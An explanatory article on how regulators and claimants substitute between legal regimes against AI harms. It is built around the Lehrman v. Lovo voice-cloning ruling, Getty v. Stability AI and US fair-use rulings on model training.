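# When one legal route against an AI harm fails: how enforcers and companies move between laws

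## What are the legal routes against an AI harm, and how does one close?

Many laws can apply to the harms AI systems cause. A company can clone an actor's voice, train a model on a photographer's pictures without paying, build a face-search tool from strangers' online photos, or run a chatbot that produces sexual images of real people. No single statute in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union makes companies liable for all of these harms. Lawyers and regulators instead use a patchwork of overlapping and incomplete laws, most of which legislatures and courts developed for other purposes. A person with a real grievance often finds that the obvious law does not apply, and looks for another.

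A legal route is a law together with an enforcer who can use it to stop, punish or win compensation for an AI harm. The enforcer may be a regulator, a prosecutor, a state attorney general or a private claimant. Some laws are open only to certain enforcers. For example, only the government can enforce the federal statute against deceptive business conduct, mainly through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so a customer misled by an AI company has to rely on a state statute. The company or person the enforcer acts against is the target, and what a successful enforcer obtains is the remedy, such as damages, a fine, an order to stop or deletion of data. A route is closed when an enforcer cannot use it for a given harm. Substitution is the use of a second route because the first is closed or because the enforcer expects the first to fail.

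Scholars have studied similar moves under other names. In international law, Laurence Helfer used the term "regime shifting" in 2004 for governments that move intellectual property disputes from trade treaties to health, biodiversity or human rights bodies. Forum shopping, an older term from civil procedure, means picking the court most likely to favour one's side. Zachary Clopton and others who study redundant enforcement examine what the public gains or loses when agencies and private claimants can both pursue the same conduct.

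### Six ways a route closes

1. The harm lacks an element that the law requires: copyright does not protect the attributes of a voice, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025).
2. A defence or immunity applies: a developer that copied pictures to train a model can answer that the copying was fair use.
3. Another law displaces the claim: a state unfair-competition claim that complains of nothing but copying usually gives way to the federal Copyright Act.
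4. The conduct or the company lies outside the territory: Getty Images dropped its main UK claims against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.
5. The regulator's remit does not reach the harm, or the regulator declines to act: Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, could not investigate illegal images that the standalone Grok chatbot created.
6. The enforcer wins but cannot collect: Clearview AI, a US face-search company, has ignored about €100 million in European fines.

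Copyright claims often run into trouble because a required element is missing. Copyright protects an author's original expression, but not facts, ideas or methods. *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms* (Geddes, 2024) gives the example of a photographer who can stop others from copying the angle, lighting and composition of a dog photograph, but not from photographing the same dog. A court comparing an AI image with a training image therefore has to separate the protected expression from the idea before asking whether an ordinary observer would find the images substantially similar. An artist generally has no copyright claim when a model imitates their style without reproducing any one picture.

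A missing formality can also close a route. US copyright owners generally have to register a work before they can sue over it. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing a work's title, author or terms of use, does not require registration. Its statutory damages, which a claimant can recover without proving the amount of the loss, run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. These claims are difficult because, as Geddes explains, the claimant must show that the company knew, or should have known, both that the information was gone and that its removal would help or hide infringement.

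A defence can defeat a claim even when the claimant proves every element. Courts deciding on fair use ask, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it damages the original's market. Some facts about AI training favour fair use, since models extract facts and statistics that nobody owns and seldom reproduce a training work. Others weigh against it, since developers train models to produce things that compete with those works, and some owners have sold licences to AI companies, which suggests a market that unpaid copying undercuts. In August 2026 Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026) still described whether AI training is fair use as unsettled in US courts. An enforcer can spend years on a route without knowing whether it is closed. The publishers in that dispute first sued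 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, in October 2023, and in March 2026 they asked the court to reject its fair use defence.

Immunities can end a case much earlier. The best known in this field is Section 230, a US statute that says online services are not to be treated as the publisher of content supplied by others. It plainly covers a site that hosts a user's defamatory post, but it is much less clear whether it covers a company whose own model wrote the words.

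US lawyers call the displacement of one law by another preemption. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order on federal preemption of state AI laws, as the law firm Alston & Bird reported. Such an order can direct federal agencies to act against state statutes, but only an act of Congress, or a regulation based on one, can displace them. State AI laws subject to such an order are therefore doubtful routes rather than closed ones, though an enforcer choosing where to spend money may treat the two alike.

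Territory closed most of Getty's case against Stability AI before the judge could rule on the central question, whether UK law permits AI training. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records that by trial Getty, a picture agency, had given up its claims over training and over the model's outputs, and that its database right claim fell with them. The main copyright question left was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy" by making its model available in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that it had not, and a year later Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Neither court had to decide whether training was lawful. When territory closes a claim over training, the courts of the country where the training took place remain open.

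Regulators can choose to close a route. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that the agency had accused of helping users produce false product reviews. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the agency said that the administration's AI Action Plan directed it to remove burdens on innovation and that the original complaint had not made out a violation. The first ground is a policy that a later administration can reverse, but the second, a missing legal element, may last longer. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025), read the decision as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its power over unfair practices. Neither ground binds a state attorney general enforcing a state statute.

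A route can also close after the law itself has worked, when the authorities do not manage to collect the fine. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands all fined Clearview under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, but the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) found that the company had paid nothing. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, which leaves the authorities little to seize.

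### The main regimes

The table lists eight bodies of law that enforcers have used or might use against AI harms. The entries are simplified and describe US law unless otherwise noted.

| Regime | Who can act | What the enforcer must show | Usual remedy | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Owner of the work | A protected work, and copying of its original expression | Damages, often statutory; order to stop | Ideas, styles and voices fall outside; fair use |
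| Trademark | Owner of the mark; under the Lanham Act, also a person whose identity falsely suggests endorsement | A mark or identity that buyers recognise, and likely confusion | Order to stop; damages or the target's profits | No confusion, or a voice or style that does not work as a mark |
| Right of publicity | The person concerned | Commercial use of name, image or voice without consent | Damages; order to stop | Rules differ by state; many expressive uses are exempt |
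| Deceptive practices law | FTC, state attorneys general and, under many state statutes, consumers | A misleading statement or unfair practice that matters to consumers | Order to stop; refunds; penalties | Regulator's priorities; proof of consumer harm |
| Data protection (EU and UK) | Data protection authority, often after a complaint; individuals in court | Use of personal data without a lawful basis, or against a person's rights | Fine; ban; deletion of data | Company with no assets or office within reach |
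| Online safety (UK) | Ofcom | A service within the Online Safety Act that failed in its duties | Fine; in serious cases, a court order to block the service | Service or content outside the Act |
| Product liability | The injured person | A defect, and an injury that it caused | Damages | Doubt whether software is a product; proof of cause; Section 230 |
| Contract | A party to the agreement | An agreement, a breach and a loss | Damages | No agreement with the company, or terms that the company wrote |

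Whether a legal route helps the person harmed often depends on who can use it. UK online safety law carries some of the heaviest penalties among these routes, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, but only Ofcom can impose them. Data protection law gives individuals a larger role. According to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*, the Greek authority fined Clearview €20 million after a non-profit, Homo Digitalis, complained on behalf of a woman because the company had not met her request to see her own data.

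Some legal routes also depend on one another. *AI Machine Learning*, a 2023 post on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, was doubtful about the alternatives to copyright for visual artists. Only about half of US states had a right-of-publicity statute, though most recognised the right in some form, and some states protected only celebrities. An illustrator would also have to show that people who saw an advertisement in her style took it for her own work, and therefore for her endorsement. An unfair competition claim needs an underlying wrong, which in the artists' lawsuits of the time was copyright infringement, so it was likely to fail if the copyright claim did.

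### Moving to a second law, and pleading several at once

An enforcer may try one law, fail, and turn to another. Or a claimant may plead many laws in a single complaint and see the court dismiss all but one or two. Someone who knows only that a copyright claim failed and a publicity claim went ahead, for example, cannot tell which of these happened.

Private claimants in the US have a strong reason to plead everything at once, because a final judgment extinguishes their "claim", win or lose. Courts often take the wording of this rule, called claim preclusion, from the *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. William & Mary's *Sections from the 2nd Restatement of Judgments* reproduces the main provisions. The claim covers every right to a remedy that arises from the same transaction or connected series of transactions. Courts decide pragmatically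 what belongs together, based on whether the facts are related in time, space, origin or motivation. A claimant cannot avoid the rule by bringing a second suit with a new legal theory or a request for a different remedy. So a voice actor who sued over a clone in copyright alone, and lost on the merits, could not normally bring a publicity claim over the same clone later.

Courts defend the rule on grounds of fairness and economy. Open Casebook's *Claim and Issue Preclusion* gives the usual reasons, that nobody should have to litigate the same dispute twice and that judgments should have lasting effect. The Montana Supreme Court (2024), borrowing from a federal appeals court, described the modern rule as "a kind of common-law compulsory joinder requirement". The rule has limits. American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Judgments 2d* reports a 2020 trademark dispute in which the US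 Supreme Court held that two suits between the same companies were not the same claim, because they involved different marks and conduct and shared no "common nucleus of operative facts".

A sensible lawyer therefore puts every plausible theory into the first complaint. Two voice actors pleaded sixteen counts against the voice-cloning company Lovo, and Judge Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, allowed mainly those under New York publicity, consumer and contract law to proceed. The actors did not move from copyright to publicity law, since they pleaded both in the same complaint. They may well have expected the copyright counts to fail, which would make the others substitutes in a sense, but we can't tell from the complaint, because the rule would have led them to plead the same counts whatever they expected.

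A second lawsuit doesn't necessarily mean a move to a different law either. In October 2025 a judge refused to let the music publishers add a claim to their first copyright case over Anthropic's alleged downloading of lyrics from pirate libraries. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic’s alleged bittorrenting* (2025), the publishers would probably lose that claim for good if the case reached a final judgment. In January 2026, while the first case was still running, they filed a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, also under copyright law. By March, Anthropic was asking the court to pause the new case because the two overlapped, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers’ Second Lawsuit* (2026).

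Better evidence of substitution comes from the order of events and the enforcer's stated reasons. Claim preclusion binds only the parties to the first case and those closely tied to them, so a regulator, a prosecutor or another victim can still try a different law. The clearest moves therefore tend to involve a change of enforcer. For example, after Clearview's fines went unpaid, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, explaining that criminal procedure reaches individuals and allows action across the EU. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) likewise presented the case as a test of whether prosecutors can succeed where administrative fines have had limited success. Timing without a stated reason is weaker evidence. The UK's data protection regulator opened its inquiry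 into Grok on the day Ofcom explained the gap in its own powers, which is consistent with substitution but also with two regulators working in parallel.

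## How can some claims survive when others fail on the same facts? A voice-cloning case

Each law requires a claimant to prove different things, so the same facts can satisfy one law and fall short under another. *Lehrman v. Lovo*, in which the two voice actors pleaded sixteen counts, shows this unusually clearly because Judge Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan analyzed their claims in a single sixty-page opinion on 10 July 2025. The trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, called the opinion a useful map but said she might not agree with every detail.

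### What the actors say happened

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. At this stage of a case, a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true, so what follows is mostly the actors' account.

In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" approached Sage on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. The actors believe he was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, he told her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would only be heard internally, so he needed no rights. She received $400. In May 2020 a Lovo employee using an anonymous account hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". Before delivering the work, Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the buyer would not use the scripts for any other project. He received $1,200.

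Lovo sells subscriptions to a text-to-speech generator called Genny. In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast episode narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. The actors then found that Lovo was selling clones of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played part of Sage's real recording alongside the clone in a 2020 pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyer complained, Lovo acknowledged making both voices from the Fiverr recordings. It said it had permission, sales were negligible, and it had taken the voices down anyway. The actors say both voices stayed available.

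They sued in May 2024 under the Lanham Act and New York law. They added copyright claims in September 2024, once the Copyright Office had registered their recordings.

### The claims and the results

| Claim | What the actors had to show | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright: Sage's original recording | Copying of the recording itself, without a licence | Continues | Lovo used a clip to promote its product |
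| Copyright: training | Copying that infringed a specific right of the owner | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright: the clones | Output that reproduces the recorded sounds | Dismissed | The Copyright Act permits imitation of a recording |
| Copyright: customers' use of the clones | Infringement by a customer | Dismissed | No sign that a customer copied the recordings |
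| Lanham Act: false association | A voice that works as a mark, and likely confusion | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a brand |
| Lanham Act: false advertising | A false statement about certain features of a product, and resulting injury | Dismissed | Licensing status is not one of those features |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Use of a person's voice in New York for advertising or trade, without written consent | Continues | "Voice" includes a digital clone |
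| New York General Business Law, sections 349 and 350 | Materially misleading conduct aimed at consumers, and injury | Continues | Lovo promised customers rights it may not have had |
| Contract | An agreement, its essential terms and a breach | Continues | The Fiverr messages can count as a signed writing |
| Fraud | A lie about a present fact, and out-of-pocket loss | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim |
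| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Varies | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

The actors gave up three further counts themselves, after conceding that the customer named in them, "John Doe", did not exist.

### Why copyright in a recording does not cover the voice

A copyright in a sound recording protects the particular sounds fixed in it. The owner can stop others from duplicating those sounds, remixing them or selling copies. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, however, a new recording of independently made sounds does not infringe that copyright, even if those sounds imitate the old ones. A tribute singer can therefore record a very close impression of a famous performance without infringing the original recording, but may still need a licence for the song.

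Oetken treated the clones as impressions of this kind. Genny spoke sentences that Lehrman and Sage had never recorded. The actors alleged that it reproduced qualities such as pitch, timbre, cadence and breathiness, but not that it had ever output a perfect copy of one of their recordings. In the judge's view, they were asking for copyright in the voices themselves, which are too abstract to qualify. He drew on an earlier appeal over the rapper 50 Cent, in which the court had distinguished the sound of a performer's voice from the recording that embodies it. He left open the possibility that a clone might someday generate the same words with the same sonic attributes as a protected recording.

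It made no difference that Lovo fed the actors' actual recordings into a machine, whereas a human impressionist listens and then performs. Lovo did that before any clone spoke, and it is the subject of the separate training claim. The actors lost that claim, for the moment, because they had said only that Lovo "used" their voices to train Genny, without describing training even in general terms. The judge could not work out which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo had infringed. He thought the gap might be easy to fill from public information about AI systems and allowed the actors to try again. Lovo had also raised fair use, in one sentence. The judge refused to dismiss the claim on that basis, but noted that a California judge had recently found Anthropic's training on books to be fair use, and he left Lovo free to argue the defence properly later.

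The claim over Sage's own recording was simpler. Lovo appeared to concede that it had played part of the real recording in its 2020 presentations, and its main answer was that Fiverr's terms gave it the copyright. The terms do transfer copyright to the buyer by default, but for voice-over work the buyer gets only basic rights, which exclude commercials, and has to pay extra to promote a product. Lovo conceded that it had not bought the extra rights. It also argued that Sage had sued too late, since copyright claims expire after three years. In the New York federal courts, that period starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it, and nothing suggested that Sage could have known before she heard the podcast.

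### Why trademark law did not help

The Lanham Act claims failed for a different reason, although Oetken rejected Lovo's arguments that a voice alone can never be protected under the Act and that the actors were not celebrities. Courts have long allowed claims over a celebrity's image or persona, and one federal appeals court allowed a claim over altered recordings of a famous sports broadcaster. A claimant need not be a celebrity, as long as enough people recognise the face or voice for confusion to be possible.

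The obstacle was that a mark has to identify where a product comes from. Lehrman's and Sage's clients pay for recordings of their voices, so the voice is the product. The judge compared the case to one in which Babe Ruth's daughters sued a publisher for putting photographs of the baseball player in a calendar. They lost, although almost everyone recognised Ruth, because the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. The actors would have needed evidence, such as advertising spending or consumer surveys, that buyers treat their voices mainly as brands.

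He also worried about the consequences of the actors' theory. If a newcomer to the business had a natural voice that happened to sound like Sage's, Sage could sue the newcomer for using it, because the Lanham Act does not require intent to copy. Such rights can also be sold. Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, and a court later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business.

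This is a good argument against trademark rights in voices generally, but a weaker reason to excuse Lovo, which built its clones from the actors' own recordings. New York's publicity statute better distinguishes a company that sells a clone of Sage's voice from a newcomer who naturally sounds like her, because the company is using Sage's voice and the newcomer is presumably using only her own.

### The publicity statute and Lovo's two main objections

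New York courts do not recognise a general right of privacy or publicity, so the legislature created a limited one. Under sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, a living person can sue over the use of their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The actors had to show that people could recognise the voices as theirs, but not that they were famous, that anyone was confused or that a particular recording was copied. Lovo's marketing supported their case, because the company had advertised its clones as practically indistinguishable from the originals. Giving the voices invented names did not defeat the claim. In a footnote, the judge also rejected Lovo's passing suggestion that the Copyright Act displaced the claim, because the New York statute protects a person's identity.

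Lovo's main objection was that New York had added section 50-f to the law to cover "digital replicas" of people who have died, so legislators must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. This is a standard way of reading statutes, but it works only if the legislators had some reason to mention both. Oetken found that they had none, because the existing law already protected living people and the amendment extended that protection to the dead. In 2018, before the amendment, New York's highest court had ruled on a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a video game character. Lohan lost because the character was not recognisably her, but the court accepted that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under the existing law. The Lohan case concerned images, but Oetken saw no principled reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". If anything, he thought "voice" was broader,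 because the word does not suggest any particular medium.

The time limit was a more serious threat. Section 51 claims expire one year after first publication, whether or not the person knew about it. Lovo had published much of the material well before May 2023, a year before the actors sued, so the late discovery that saved Sage's copyright claim did not help here. Under an exception for republication, however, a new publication on a separate occasion starts a new year. Earlier cases had involved a fixed photograph or a single commercial, whereas Lovo's software could keep producing new speech in the actors' voices for as long as the clones were on sale. "If the republication exception is applicable anywhere, it is here," the judge wrote. He held that the actors might plausibly find evidence of republication and that Lovo had the burden of proving otherwise, but he did not finally decide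 that the claim was in time.

Lovo did not raise a free speech defence. New York courts exempt newsworthy uses and matters of public interest from the statute, so a company with a different product, such as a satire programme, might do better than Lovo.

### The same misstatement under two laws

Lovo told paying subscribers that they would get full commercial rights to whatever they generated. If New York law entitled Lehrman and Sage to refuse consent, that statement was wrong. The actors sued over it under both the Lanham Act and the state's deceptive practices law. The Lanham Act claim failed, but the state claim went ahead.

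The federal false advertising rule covers only misstatements about the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods and services. Oetken followed earlier decisions that a false claim to hold a licence does not fit any of these, because a licence concerns the seller's legal position and the clone sounds the same with or without one. The narrow reading of "qualities" also keeps claimants from using the advertising rule as a substitute for copyright, after the Supreme Court stopped them from using trademark law that way in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). In 2024, however, another judge in the same court allowed a false advertising claim against a golf company that said it had licences from the owners of well-known courses, because customers could take the licences as a sign that the simulated courses were genuine.

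Sections 349 and 350 of New York's General Business Law have no such list of features. They treat a statement as materially misleading if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. Lovo's subscribers paid for voices they could use freely and got voices that might expose them to a lawsuit under the publicity statute, so they received less than Lovo had promised. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the outcomes differed because the state law is broader.

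For the state claim, the actors could not rely on what Lovo had told them on Fiverr, because they were there as sellers rather than consumers. Lovo argued that they could not sue because nobody had misled them about the subscriptions. But New York lets a business sue when deception of consumers diverts customers from it, and the actors alleged that Lovo could take their clients only by claiming that its voices were legal to use. The claim also had to involve harm to the public. A group of models had earlier lost on this point after businesses used their photographs without permission, which the appeals court regarded as a private dispute. Lovo had gone further by reselling the voices to customers, who then faced legal risk themselves.

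The surviving consumer claim partly depends on the publicity claim. The judge thought Lovo's promise was accurate under federal copyright and trademark law, and inaccurate only because of sections 50 and 51. If the actors eventually lose under those sections, the consumer claim may have no false statement to rest on. The actors also could not have based the consumer claim on a missing copyright licence, because the Copyright Act would displace it.

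### Chat messages as a contract

In their contract claim, the actors alleged that they had sold recordings on agreed conditions and that Lovo had broken those conditions. Lovo invoked the Statute of Frauds, under which certain agreements are void unless they are in writing and signed. In New York, these include agreements that cannot be performed within a year.

The actors said that the rule did not apply because they had delivered the recordings quickly. Judge Oetken disagreed, since the promises restricted Lovo's use of the recordings indefinitely. But he found that the Fiverr messages could serve as the required writing. Under New York law, electronic messages can qualify, and any symbol counts as a signature if the sender meant to be bound by it. The messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on use. Lovo objected that they did not name all the parties, because its people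 had used screen names. Oetken answered that the law requires names for sales at public auction, not for contracts in general, and that Lovo's agents could bind it under any name.

He added that Lovo's position was odd because Fiverr's terms of service were the only plausible source of Lovo's right to use the recordings. If neither the terms nor the messages bound anyone, Lovo "would essentially have stolen" the recordings. Whether the writings are sufficient is still a question of fact.

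The fraud claim failed partly because the contract claim succeeded. In New York, a claimant cannot turn a broken promise into fraud just by saying that the other side never meant to keep it. Fraud damages are also limited to out-of-pocket losses, and the actors had not put a figure on the difference between what their recordings were worth and what Lovo paid. The Civil Rights Law, which gave the actors one of their best claims, also defeated their unjust enrichment and conversion claims because it replaces common-law claims over the use of a person's identity. The judge applied the same reasoning to unfair competition.

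### Midler and Waits

Singers faced a similar problem decades before voice-cloning software. In the 1980s an advertising agency working for Ford wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency, which had a licence for the song, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) the federal appeals court for the western states agreed that nobody can copyright a voice. Midler had no claim under California's publicity statute, because it covered the use of her actual voice and the agency had used another woman's. She had no unfair competition claim either, since she was not competing with the defendants. But the court held that California's common law gives a singer a claim when a seller deliberately imitates her distinctive and widely known voice to sell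 a product. Oetken quoted the judgment's line that the human voice "is one of the most palpable ways identity is manifested".

Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials, sued Frito-Lay over a radio advertisement for corn chips in which a singer imitated his rasping style. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the same appeals court upheld the jury's verdict on voice misappropriation and also accepted that Waits had a Lanham Act claim for false endorsement, the claim that Lehrman and Sage lost. The cases differ because listeners who thought they heard Waits in the advertisement might think he approved of the chips, while a Lovo customer who picks "Kyle Snow" from a menu is choosing a voice for a narration and has no particular reason to think about Lehrman's approval.

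Even so, the older cases would probably not have helped the two actors much. They depend on a widely known voice, and most people who have heard Lehrman in an advertisement could not name him. They also rest on California's common law, while New York has only its statute. However, Oetken read the word "voice" in New York's statute as covering imitation by software, while the *Midler* court read California's statute as not covering imitation by another singer.

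### What the ruling left open, and the bankruptcy

A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would give the claimant a case. Nobody has testified, and Lovo has not been found liable. It could still contest whether listeners recognise the clones, whether the messages overrode Fiverr's terms, and whether it published anything new in the actors' voices within the year. The dismissals are firmer where the judge relied on the law itself. He did not let the actors rewrite the Lanham Act claims or the copyright claim over the clones, though an appeals court could disagree and other trial judges need not follow him. The proposed class action for other voice actors survived with the individual claims, mainly because Lovo had not challenged it separately.

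The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 that described the training more fully, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a running log of the case on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim. In October, Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) said the new version was still "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored". The judge scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026.

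The hearing did not take place. On 27 May 2026 Lovo filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, the form of US bankruptcy in which a trustee sells a company's assets and pays its creditors. The filing automatically stops existing lawsuits against the company, new ones over earlier conduct, and the enforcement of earlier judgments, according to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day. The company listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), so it seems to have put little or no value on the actors' disputed claims. Creditors can normally ask for a share of whatever the trustee recovers, but on those figures the actors would receive at most a share of about $245,000, even if they won completely. The pause also left the training claim undecided.

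## Where do rights holders turn when copyright does not reach AI training?

The training claim that Lovo's bankruptcy left undecided is the main claim in most copyright suits against AI companies. Photographers, novelists, record labels and newspapers object that developers copied their work to build a commercial product and paid nothing. Getty Images had to drop this claim in Britain, and in June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for the developers. Rights holders have also sued over how developers obtained the works, what the finished models contain, and what the models produce for users.

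### Getty's fallback argument in Britain

Getty shows its pictures online under a watermark and gives clean versions to customers who pay for a licence. In 2023 it sued Stability AI, an English company, over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures and their captions to train the model. Mrs Justice Smith (2025) heard the case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, in a twelve-day trial in June 2025.

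Shortly before closing arguments, Getty dropped its claims over training, outputs and its database right. It had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. It dropped the outputs claim because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which already gave Getty most of what a court could have ordered.

Getty still had an argument that did not depend on where the model was trained. It claimed secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this test because Stability had copied Getty's pictures to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

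Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object, and that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. Smith rejected the first argument because it would leave authors unprotected whenever someone copied and sold their work electronically. But she accepted that an article has to contain a copy at some point to be an infringing copy. She relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's pictures and never have, so she dismissed the claim on 4 November 2025.

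Getty had warned that developers could copy works abroad and then import the results. Smith answered that Parliament cannot have meant to ban imports of something that is not an infringing copy. This is a fair reading of the statute, but it leaves the gap Getty warned about.

The outcome depended heavily on what Getty conceded. The judgment's glossary describes memorisation, which happens when a model sees one training image too often and stops generalising from it. A week after the ruling, in a suit by the music rights society GEMA, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics. A claimant who can get a model to reproduce a work closely may therefore do better than Getty, at least for that work.

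Smith also made findings in case an appeal court disagrees with her. Stability had let people in the UK download several versions of the model, perhaps millions of times, and she would have counted those downloads as imports. She would not have counted use through DreamStudio, Stability's website, because the model stayed on servers abroad. So even if Getty wins on appeal, the import rule would not cover a company that keeps its weights on foreign servers and sells access to the model.

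### What Getty won over watermarks

Stable Diffusion was trained on watermarked pictures and sometimes reproduced Getty's watermark in the images it generated. Getty argued that this infringed its registered trade marks. That claim depends on what British users see, so it did not matter where the training took place.

Getty's trade mark claim succeeded in part. Smith found infringement where early versions of Stable Diffusion, used through Stability's own services, produced iStock watermarks (iStock is a Getty brand), and where version 2 produced a Getty Images watermark. She based these findings on a handful of sample images and said it was impossible to know how many similar watermarks users had generated. For later versions, there was no evidence that any UK user had generated one. She rejected the claim that Stability had damaged the reputation of Getty's marks or taken unfair advantage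 of it, and declined to rule on passing off, the English claim for misrepresenting goods as someone else's.

The trade mark claim covered only a visible side effect of training, the watermarks in the output. A developer can avoid such a claim by removing them, without paying for the photographs or ceasing to use them. In a follow-up ruling on 16 December in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) noted that Stability had already retired all the models at issue.

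In that ruling, Smith also dismissed the abandoned claims, because Getty had fought them through to closing arguments at vast expense. She had the order record those circumstances so that nobody could later suggest, in the UK or elsewhere, that she had decided the claims on their merits. This matters to Getty, which is also suing Stability in the United States.

The judge refused Stability permission to appeal over the trade marks, but let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point that no court had considered for an AI model. Pinsent Masons reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. The court has not yet given judgment.

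### Three American rulings on training

Fair use is the main obstacle to copyright claims in the United States, where much of the training takes place. Courts have reached different results in the three best-known cases.

| Case | Product | Copying for training | Use of pirate libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Claude, a general chatbot | Fair use | Not fair use; settled for $1.5 billion |
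| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Llama, a general language model | Fair use on the evidence given | Judged together with training; a claim over uploading went on |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, September 2026 | A legal search tool | Not fair use | Did not arise |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Alsup held that training was fair use because the model used the books to produce something new, and that scanning purchased books was fair use because it only changed their format. Anthropic had also kept the pirated copies as a permanent general library. Alsup did not think that later training excused this, and he ordered a trial over those copies.

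The authors were still suing under copyright law, but over a different act of copying, which the fair use ruling on training did not protect. This claim was also much riskier for Anthropic. US copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The class covered roughly 480,000 works, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to more than $70 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

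Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained. Most of the seven million downloads fell outside the class, partly because the class was limited to books registered promptly with the Copyright Office. An author whose publisher had failed to register promptly got nothing from the settlement.

Developers can also easily avoid the claim in future by buying a copy of each book. Authors would then earn only the price of one copy of each book, far less than most of them want for a training licence. The claim remains attractive for past downloads, though. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies over copies from pirate libraries.

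Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different view of pirated copies in *Kadrey*. He thought a court should judge the downloading in light of its purpose, which was training, so if the training was fair use, the downloading probably was too. One claim remained, that Meta had uploaded parts of the books to others while downloading them, as file-sharing software often does. If other courts follow Chhabria, authors will find it much harder to get a settlement like Anthropic's.

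The two judges also disagreed about competition from AI-written books. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing writers. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because a model can produce enormous numbers of competing works very quickly. He expected this "market dilution" to make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases, but the thirteen authors before him had barely argued it. They relied on Llama's ability to repeat short passages, of about fifty words at most, and on lost licence fees, which he did not accept as a relevant harm. Meta won because these authors presented too little evidence and argument, so a better-prepared claimant could bring the same claim.

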